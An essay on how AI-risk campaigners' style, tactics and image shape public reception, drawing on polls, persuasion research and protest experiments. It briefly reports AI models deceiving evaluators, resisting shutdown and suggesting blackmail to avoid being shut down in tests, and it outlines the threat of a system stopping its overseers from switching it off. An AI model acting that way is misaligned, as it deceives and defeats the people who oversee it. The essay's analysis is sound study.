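# How the style and image of advocacy groups affect the reception of AI risk messages

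## Who campaigns about AI risk, and what would it mean for their style to matter?

Several advocacy groups, most of them only a few years old, warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction. Some brief legislators in private or collect the signatures of famous scientists. Others pay YouTubers, march past company offices or block the doors, and in 2025 a handful of people went on hunger strike. Many people inside and outside these groups believe that people will react differently to a warning from a professor in a suit than to the same warning through a megaphone. That belief is plausible, but it combines several claims that each need their own evidence.

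The warning is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, which a few companies are trying to build. Engineers train such a system rather than write its behaviour line by line, and nobody has a dependable way to ensure that it ends up with the goals they wanted. Proponents of the argument cite evidence, summarised in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), that current models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. The institute is a research and polling group. Developers can tolerate such failures today, but proponents argue that they could not if the system ran critical infrastructure or designed its own successor, and that a system cleverer than its overseers might stop them from switching it off.

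An AI risk message is a public claim about the dangers of AI, usually paired with a demand. These demands range from safety tests before release, to a pause until developers can show that they have control, to a ban on superintelligence. However, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by autumn some AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

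### The campaigners

For years, people who worried about AI mostly avoided publicity. They took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, calls this approach the "inside game". Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

Two American nonprofits stayed close to that tradition when they first went public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. Both documents relied on their signatories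 for influence. The Future of Life Institute has since broadened its methods. It has funded 30 media projects on AI safety, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and its communications chief boasts of a declaration whose endorsers include labour unions and a conservative think tank.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, briefs lawmakers and pays to reach other people's audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

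PauseAI holds polite marches and forbids its members to do anything illegal. Its American branch works to keep its message bipartisan. The group's protests have often been very small, which Holly Elmore, the American branch's executive director, attributed to temperament, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." Stop AI, by contrast, practises civil disobedience, meaning that its members break laws openly and without violence, for instance by blocking the entrance to a company's offices.

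The newest campaign is much broader. The organisation Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page announcing it, lists 18 partners. Most are not AI groups, such as National Nurses United, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Food & Water Watch. Irreplaceable objects to AI's effects on jobs, privacy and the climate as well as the risk of extinction, and it takes the nuclear freeze rally of 1982 as its model. For the extinction claim, it relies on quotations from two senators and several current and former laboratory staff, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

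Not all of these groups want to be associated with one another. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in 2025 that a popular movement would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office, had left a brief PauseAI protest frustrated. He told Transformer that you pressure a company by coming every day and "by actually being annoying."

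### What counts as style

Leicht and Trazzi are arguing about tactics, such as publishing a letter, holding a march or sitting down in a doorway. Style also includes the speaker's profession, age, sex, politics and clothes, as well as their tone. A speaker can describe the same danger in the language of a risk assessment or of a disaster film.

In practice, an advocate's image, tone, political associations and claims reach an audience together. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, skated to the stage on inline skates to address a gathering of content creators in Berkeley. He wore a muscle tank and had long golden hair. When he meets strangers in bars and airports, he likes to tell them, "I think we might all die." He has also appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. If someone came away from Ladish unconvinced,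 that reaction alone would not show whether they were put off by the skates, the bluntness or the senator, or simply thought the claim was false.

Source effects need to be distinguished from substantive objections. A source effect is a change in how people receive a message because of who delivers it, when the content stays the same. A substantive objection is a reason for rejecting the message based on its premises, reasoning or proposed remedy, and it applies no matter who delivers the message. The test for an effect of the speaker, tactics or tone is whether people's verdict changes when the delivery changes but the claim, evidence and demand stay the same.

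Real campaigns rarely isolate the effect of style, because groups with different styles usually ask for different things. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred standards by 66% to 21%. A group that marches for a freeze could therefore lose support to a group that lobbies for standards even if no voter objected to marching. Wording further complicates the comparison. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to a conditional ban in friendlier language. The institute has a stake in the debate and recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the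 gap between support for standards and support for a ban is too wide for these problems to account for all of it.

A change of tone can come closer to a clean comparison. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, released one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's research paper, and by his account the video went on to 10 million views. One creator's story is weak evidence, and YouTube's recommendations are unpredictable. Even if the new word caused the entire increase, the view count doesn't show whether viewers became more worried about AI or thought better of the people who worry about it.

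### Five outcomes that people confuse

Someone who calls a protest a success or a disaster may be thinking of any of five outcomes. The first is approval of the group, meaning whether people like the campaigners and find their methods acceptable. The second is belief in the risk, which researchers can measure by asking how likely or how worrying a catastrophe is. The third is support for the policy, which differs from belief in the risk because a person can back strict safety tests to protect jobs or children without thinking about extinction. The fourth is salience, or how important people rank the issue compared with others, not which side they take. The fifth is willingness to do something that takes time, money or some other sacrifice, such as writing to a legislator, donating, changing a vote or attending a protest.

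It is easy to find cases among AI campaigners where some of the five occur without the others. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that many of the movement's new political allies support its policies without sharing its worst fears. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, acted without being persuaded. He took ControlAI's sponsorship and helped carry its message to a very large audience, but told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

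Protest can also change people's opinion of a group without changing their opinion of its cause. A driver stuck for an hour behind activists who have glued themselves to a motorway to demand better-insulated homes may come to loathe them but think the same about insulation as she did before. Insulate Britain blocked roads for this cause in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, and the group later declared that it had failed to reach its goals. But Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, credits the blockades with drawing much more attention to home insulation, Transformer reports. More moderate groups then made progress with the government, though it is hard to know how much the blockades helped them. The case concerns climate policy, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but it shows that a protest's unpopularity does not by itself establish that it failed.

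Some disagreements about style are disagreements about which outcome to pursue. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, sees a "massive awareness gap" and pays to reach more people to close it. Trazzi thinks the public is already largely convinced and needs to be told that it has a voice. Leicht worries that a mass movement would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. All three could be right about the effects they care about.

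### What the public already thinks

How much each outcome can change depends on current opinion, and in late 2026 Americans were already uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

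Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same week, asked about extinction more directly. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not concerned. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A smaller share, 30%, wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from the same month, found the same preference for slowing over stopping.

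The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac interviews both took place only weeks after a burst of public warnings from people inside the AI companies, so they may have measured concern at a high point. But the underlying concern predated those warnings. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a randomly recruited panel, found that 65% in early spring and 68% in the summer said government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference within sampling error. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every one, though the numbers varied a good deal with the wording.

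It is less clear how deeply people worry about extinction. Roser reads Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk to human survival. That reading is reasonable, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

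According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A coalition of mostly progressive groups, like the one behind the walkout, may therefore be speaking mainly to people who already agree with it.

AI's salience to voters is lower still. Before the November midterm elections, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% named AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy was named by 85%, health care by 69% and the war with Iran by 64%. The same three issues came top in Gallup's survey of registered voters, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).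 The share naming AI is not negligible, but some of those respondents will have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills. Opposition to new data centres nearby, for example, rose from 49% to 61% in the few months between the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Much of the public may already agree with campaigners about AI risk. Three in four Americans voice some concern about human survival, and even more back binding safety standards, so a change of style has limited room to raise either figure, though it could still turn mild concern into strong concern or drive existing supporters away. Style has far more room to affect whether people act on their views. Unlike answering a survey, walking out of work can cost a day's pay, and whether a campaign's style makes people more or less willing to accept that kind of loss is often the more open question.

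## Why might the messenger change the verdict, and is that ever reasonable?

Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have tested whether people judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them, and have found that they often do. Some explanations attribute this to prejudice, but others describe something a careful person might do on purpose, especially on a technical subject that few listeners can check. The classic experiments dealt with submarines, university exams and vegetarians, so applying their results to AI risk messages is an extrapolation.

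### Credibility

Source credibility consists of how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four controversies of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either could end with the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (rated trustworthy by 94% of the students) or the Soviet newspaper Pravda (1%).

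When the article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards its conclusion, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss therefore concluded that distrust had interfered with accepting the material but not with learning it.

The gap varied by topic. On submarines it was 36% against zero, but on whether television would close cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. With about 30 readers per name on each topic, these differences could be noise, but they fit the idea that students relied on the name when they couldn't judge the question themselves. Most of them had been to a cinema, while few can have known much about reactors. AI risk is like the submarine question in that most people know too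 little about the subject to judge it themselves.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Unpopular AI campaigners may not see the same recovery, because Hovland and Weiss expected none where people associate a source so closely with its position that they recall the two together, and PauseAI is named after its demand. The experiment had no unsigned articles for comparison, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so.

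### How much thought the listener gives

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means how much thought a person gives to a message. People who have both the motive and the ability to weigh an argument are persuaded mainly by its quality. People who lack either rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's credentials or appearance.

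In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Some heard that it would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The students who might have to sit the exam responded mostly to the strength of the arguments for it, while the others responded mostly to whether the arguments were attributed to a national commission on education or a class of high-school pupils.

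Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distant problem is like the students who would escape the exam. Persuading her that it could arrive within a few years should make her think harder about the arguments. However, she also needs to be able to judge them, and specialists disagree about whether engineers can reliably control what goals a system ends up with. Even a worried listener may therefore judge the message by who is speaking.

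The model gives campaigners less practical help than it seems to. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, points out that it largely defines a strong argument by how audiences perceive it, which doesn't help a writer decide what to put in one.

### Belonging, pressure and reproach

Identification works through group membership. A listener who sees the speaker as a member of her own group assumes that they share interests and values, so she scrutinises the message less. Kim cites research in which Democrats and Republicans were each more willing to accept messages that members of their own party had endorsed. On this account, a nurse might take a warning about AI more seriously from her union than from a programmer.

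People can find a peer more credible than an expert. In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) asked Americans to imagine either a leading scientist or a neighbour recommending a renewable energy plan. Participants found the neighbour slightly more credible, at 0.48 against 0.44 on a scale from −1 to +1, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants were about equally interested in the plan whichever person recommended it.

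Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away your freedom to decide. A person who feels pushed towards a conclusion can restore that freedom by rejecting it. Kim's experiment, with 1,435 participants, compared two kinds of article about the effects of climate change on Miami. One relied on experts' authority, while the other explained how the scientists had reached their findings. Readers accepted the second kind more readily, although it did not increase their support for climate policy. Kim's analysis suggests that it worked mainly by making readers feel that their freedom was less threatened. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because Kim could randomly assign only the articles, not the feeling.

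If the result carries over, the message "leading scientists say we could all die, so stop" should provoke more resistance than an account of what a model did in a shutdown test. The account might still not win any more votes for a pause.

People also resent those who seem to claim moral superiority. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students what words they associated with vegetarians. Almost half gave at least one negative word, usually about character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The more a student expected vegetarians to look down on meat-eaters, the harsher the words were (correlation of −0.52). The students rated vegetarians as only slightly more moral than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as wide.

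To test whether feeling judged causes the hostility, Minson and Monin then gave 255 meat-eaters the same questions in different orders. Those who first imagined how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians slightly worse, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse. They also defended meat-eating slightly less, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, a listener can like a moral critic less while moving towards the critic's view. A small cue can be enough to set off this resentment. Leach and Dhont studied 1,409 British adults for *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, and found that omnivores were less keen to get to know a person who called an animal "someone" instead of "something".

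AI campaigners have an advantage over vegetarians in this respect. Most people eat meat, but very few build AI systems, so most of the public has no reason to feel accused. Resentment should be strongest among AI company employees, and perhaps among people who enjoy using chatbots and hear from a campaigner who refuses to use them.

### When it makes sense to weigh the speaker

Whether it is reasonable to let the messenger affect the verdict depends on whether the speaker is offering testimony or an argument. Testimony requires the listener to take the speaker's word for something. If a doctor tells you that a mole looks cancerous, her training and honesty are most of what you have to go on. An argument has steps that the listener can check, so once you have followed a stranger's proof that there is no largest prime number, it makes no difference who he is.

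AI risk messages usually contain both arguments and testimony. The claim that a system cleverer than its overseers could stop them from switching it off is an argument anyone can examine. A report that a model resisted shutdown in a test is testimony for most people, though an engineer could repeat the experiment. The claim that nobody will solve the problem in time is an expert judgement, and is about as reliable as the expert making it. Doubts about a campaigner's competence hardly affect the first claim but seriously weaken the last.

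Who is speaking matters somewhat even when they offer a real argument. A skilled advocate can make a convincing case for a false conclusion, so a listener who finds no flaw has learned little if she would have missed one anyway. Nobody has time to check every alarming argument, so it is also reasonable to use the source to decide which ones to examine, though ignoring an argument for lack of time does not refute it.

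A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a group's testimony. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a catastrophic danger. A campaign group would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, perhaps because its staff and donors made up their minds long ago. In 1,000 possible worlds that match her beliefs, the danger is real in 100, and the group warns in 90 of those. The danger is not real in the other 900, and the group warns in 540 of those. She therefore hears the warning in 630 worlds, and the danger is real in 90 of them, so her estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%.

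Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then hears a warning from an employee of an AI company who would lose a salary and friends by speaking out. This insider would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the insider would warn in 30 of the 100 where the danger is real and 27 of the 900 where it is not, so the listener's estimate should rise to 30 in 57, or about 53%.

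The insider is less likely than the group to speak up in either case. What matters is the ratio between the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for the group and 10 for the insider. Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's starting odds, here 1 to 9, by that ratio:

| What the listener observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
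|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The insider warns | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |
| The group stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| The insider stays silent | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 7% |

A group that almost always warns would tell her more by falling silent than by issuing another warning.

These probabilities are invented, and many disputes about messengers are about what the true ones are. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction and a safety chief at the company publicly agreed. The 53% needs adjusting for a case like this because the calculation assumes that the listener chose one particular insider beforehand, but the public hears from whichever employee speaks. If 100 employees each had an independent 3% chance of raising a false alarm,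 there would be a 95% chance of at least one warning even with no danger. Learning only that someone had warned should then leave the listener's estimate close to 10%. She would learn more from the number of warnings, since she should expect about three if the danger is unreal and about 30 if it is real.

Counting warnings only works if they are independent. A second insider who reached the same view separately would raise her estimate from 53% to about 92%, while one who was repeating the first would add nothing. Allegations of coordination therefore matter. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists used a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to build support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most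 good, and many of its members regard AI risk as a priority. If Wang is right, a listener should count these groups as fewer voices than they appear to be. She should still give them some weight, because people with good reasons for a belief also organise.

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticises the same movement for being too close to the AI companies. The two charges have different consequences. A movement with friends and money in the industry has a motive to play down the danger or ask for too little. If Williams is right, listeners should trust its reassurances less, but they may have reason to trust its warnings more.

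### Attacking the person

An ad hominem argument rejects a claim because of something about the person making it. Critics of AI risk campaigners got an extreme example to point to in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Gunfire hit the house two days later. Authorities said that hatred of AI had motivated the first attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan (2026) called the firebombing "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and described the suspect as a PauseAI member. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reported that a PauseAI representative condemned the attack and said the suspect had no formal role in the group.

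If Tan is right about the cause, that would be a reason to worry about how some people respond to talk of extinction, and perhaps to word the warning differently, but it has no bearing on whether companies can control a superintelligence. Ad hominem arguments are legitimate when a speaker asks for trust, because the speaker's record, motives and judgement are part of the evidence, but they fail against reasoning that listeners can check for themselves.

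Some complaints about campaigners sound personal but are substantive objections to their arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing proponents of the extinction argument. It objects that they rely on parables and never lay out their premises cleanly. If that is accurate, readers cannot check the reasoning and have to take the conclusion on trust. Mechanize has a commercial interest in AI progress, but a campaigner who dismissed the complaint for that reason would be making the same mistake as Tan, since anyone can check the book for the premises.

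### Objecting to the tone

People accuse someone of "tone policing" when they think that person is responding to a complaint's anger or alarm to avoid the complaint itself. The day after the firebombing, Altman urged supporters and critics of AI to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Muir, 2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. That is a fair question about Altman's consistency, but the answer wouldn't show whether calmer language would prevent attacks.

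An article in Tech Policy Press makes a more careful request. It links an increasingly dangerous narrative about AI to extremist violence and asks AI leaders to avoid doomerism, but insists that they be open about the risks. This causal claim may be wrong, but campaigners need evidence to answer it and can't just call it tone policing. A useful test of whether a critic is using tone as an excuse is whether they would engage with a campaigner's claim if it were put calmly.

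Tone and content can also be hard to separate. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe" are different claims about how likely and how bad the outcome is, so someone who asks a campaigner to replace the first with the second is asking for a change in content as well as tone. A critic who thinks the first is overconfident has a substantive objection, and it would be clearer to make it directly.

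### Not acting as if they believed it

The third common argument is that campaigners would behave differently if they meant what they said. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and "their openness to drastic measures." Supporters make this criticism too. In November 2026, protesters gathered at Anthropic's stock-market listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that can build more capable AI systems. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, was encouraged by the turnout but thought the protesters were far too friendly to the company. Some signs carried in-jokes, and one speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone again to explain that this meant only self-improvement. Tadepalli asked why anyone else would think the issue was urgent if the protesters wouldn't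 put it plainly.

Climate campaigners have faced a similar charge for years, and it does affect audiences. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published an experiment in which people read about a climate researcher who advised others to fly less and save energy at home. The team randomly varied what participants learned about the speaker's own carbon footprint. Their follow-up paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), recaps the results: a speaker with modest energy use at home scored 0.55 for credibility on a scale from −1 to +1, while one with a large home and a high energy bill scored 0.00. Attari concluded that climate researchers, including the three who ran the study, needed to cut their own emissions, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016).

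The follow-up, with 3,646 participants, produced a similar credibility gap. Support for the policy the speaker recommended, such as a carbon tax, fell by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale when the speaker used a lot of energy, with no clear fall for renewable energy, the most popular policy. In another experiment, speakers who had changed their behavior for the better regained most of the lost credibility.

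The credibility result is partly built into the measure. Attari and colleagues varied whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with the advice, and one of the six statements that participants rated was that it was consistent. Policy support is a cleaner measure, and it changed much less.

Sparkman and Attari compared advocates who lived unsustainably, fairly sustainably and very sustainably. An expert who never flew and ate no meat or cheese was no more credible than one who had only cut down. With experts and neighbours combined, advocates who lived very sustainably aroused slightly less interest in the energy plan than those who lived fairly sustainably, though that difference may be due to chance.

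These findings apply only partly to AI. The climate researcher fails to do what he asks of his audience. An AI campaigner who wants a treaty isn't asking the public to do anything at home, so the closest parallel is someone who warns of extinction while working for a company that builds the technology. The charge against the protesters is different because it assumes that anyone who sincerely feared extinction would do something drastic.

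One good reason to doubt that assumption is that a person can believe in an enormous danger and still think it wrong to hurt people or destroy property. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, says campaigners do act as though the threat were urgent, but that neither he nor the movement's leaders call for "lawless violence". He would accept force only as a last resort, to enforce an established government policy that someone had egregiously violated.

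The other reason for rejecting violence is strategic. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that only a global treaty restricting specialised AI hardware would work. On that view, stopping any single company, researcher or national data centre would not change the overall course, so an attack would achieve nothing even by the attacker's own standards. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that violence would turn a technical debate into a crime story and unite laboratory staff against critics.

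If sincere campaigners would mostly stay within the law for these reasons, their doing so reveals very little about their sincerity. Even proof that they were insincere would only be a reason to disregard their testimony, and their arguments would be as good or bad as before. Drastic action, such as a hunger strike, likewise shows that the campaigner believes the warning, but not that it is true.

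The charge is stronger when a campaigner passes up something legal and easy, such as stating the demand plainly on a sign. Campaigners may have reasons for that too. UnHerd (2026) reported that the AI safety movement campaigns cautiously because it wants to be taken seriously. If Tadepalli is right, some onlookers conclude from that caution that the danger can't be urgent.

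## What have disruptive protests done for other causes?

Campaigners who fear that caution makes the danger look small can turn to disruptive protest, meaning nonviolent action that causes others loss or inconvenience, such as blocking a road or an entrance. Researchers have measured public reactions to it in campaigns about the climate, animals and racial justice, so applying their results to AI is extrapolation. They mostly agree that people dislike disruptive protesters, but disagree about whether the dislike spreads to the cause. Some have found that disruptive protest helps the protesters' more polite allies.

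### The case for backlash

The best-known evidence that disruption backfires is *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six experiments comparing reactions to milder and more extreme protests. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, and covered causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. An action counted as extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway qualified as well as vandalism. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Participants' ideology and earlier views on the issue made little difference.

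Feinberg and colleagues attribute the loss of support to weaker identification with the protesters. They propose that observers consider the action immoral, feel less emotional connection to the protesters, see them as less like themselves, and so support them less. The last three experiments measured each of these steps, and participants' answers fit that order. The order is less certain than the backlash itself, because people might turn against a group first and then decide that its members are nothing like them.

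This is close to a pure source effect, since the cause stays the same and only its supporters' conduct changes. Feinberg and colleagues call extreme protest a dilemma because actions that reduce support for a movement can also put pressure on institutions and make more people aware of the movement. Some protesters are not trying to win support. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes the researchers as saying that activists who think change is largely impossible may protest as self-expression or catharsis.

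### Does the cause suffer too?

A blockade usually differs from a march in several ways at once, including its size, location and legality. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports an experiment that removed most of these differences. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In June 2023, 1,698 people in Germany read one of three versions of a made-up news story about climate protesters at the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters gathered in a park beside the building in the first version and blocked the street next to it in the second. In the third, they blocked the street and an angry driver attacked them.

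On a scale from 1 to 11, support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 when they stood in a park, 5.9 when they blocked a street and 5.6 when a driver attacked them. Support for their demands, feelings about Fridays for Future (the milder school-strike movement) and voting intentions hardly differed across the three cases.

Joly and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a mailing list, and the group was two-thirds male and leaned left. The researchers found much the same pattern among right-leaning voters and regular drivers, which makes the skewed sample less worrying. A harder problem is that participants already had an image of climate protesters. Of those who read about the gathering in the park, 23% later said the protesters had blocked a street.

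Attacks on works of art are even less popular. Climate activists targeted artworks 60 times between May 2022 and August 2024, most often in Italy. In *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, Mannoni (2026) had a randomly chosen part of a sample of 1,004 Italians read a real news report about one such protest against the Mona Lisa. More than four in five of these readers disapproved of the tactic. Yet they were about as worried about climate change, as willing to sign a petition and as likely to vote for a green party as people who had not read the report. Reading it also made no significant difference to whether participants kept a one-euro bonus or gave it to an environmental organisation.

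Mannoni could only afford a sample large enough to detect medium or large effects, so a small backlash could have gone unnoticed. A short article was also a weak test because people in the country had already been watching these protests on the news for two years.

Mannoni found that readers who approved of the tactic or were unsure about it were more worried about the climate, and more willing to join a protest, than people who had not seen the article. This difference might have existed without the article, because people who approve of attacking a painting for the climate were probably more worried than average beforehand, while the comparison group contained people of every opinion.

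Jarren Nylund and colleagues found signs that disruptive protest can help a cause while making people think less of the protesters. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes their two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the property. In both experiments, those who read about the blockade thought the activists more immoral, and identified with and supported them less, than those who read about the rally. In the UK experiment, which asked more about the climate itself, they were also more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it. The choice of target, a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre, made little difference.

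The largest experiment suggests the opposite. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered study with a representative sample of 8,001 French adults, people learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who learned about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme actions.

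Sample size may explain part of this conflict. The French sample was almost five times as large as the German one and eight times as large as the Italian one, so it could reveal a small loss of support that Joly and Mannoni would have missed. All three results are consistent with disruption usually reducing support for a cause slightly. The increase in concern that Nylund found doesn't fit this pattern, but it comes from one experiment with about 500 people and needs to be replicated.

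People's own accounts of their reactions suggest much more damage than these experiments do. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans (and 69% of Republicans) said that disruptive nonviolent protest lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, while 40% said it had no effect and 13% said it raised their support. If nearly half the public had really become less supportive, the drop should have been visible even in the smaller experiments. Many respondents were probably expressing dislike of the protests, and some may have had little support to lose.

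People can dislike protesters and still become more confident in what their movement can achieve. Mclaren and Walker (2024), in *By Any Means Necessary?*, asked Black and white Americans to read about the police killing of an unarmed Black man. Some then read about a protest, which ranged from a march to setting fire to an empty police headquarters. Both groups judged protesters more harshly the more disruptive they were, and white participants reacted more strongly. But white participants who read about a protest, even a disruptive one, became more confident that Black Lives Matter could advance racial equality.

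### How an unpopular group can help its allies

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more extreme groups change the level of support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for the extremists' behaviour. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984 in a study of donations to American civil rights organisations. He argued that the rise of more radical Black groups in the 1960s led white donors to give more to the moderate ones.

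Historical cases like this don't show which way cause and effect run, because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is already winning the attention and the money. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using two experiments. Willer and Feinberg had also worked on *The activist's dilemma*, and the new experiments tested whether the backlash they had found there could have a benefit.

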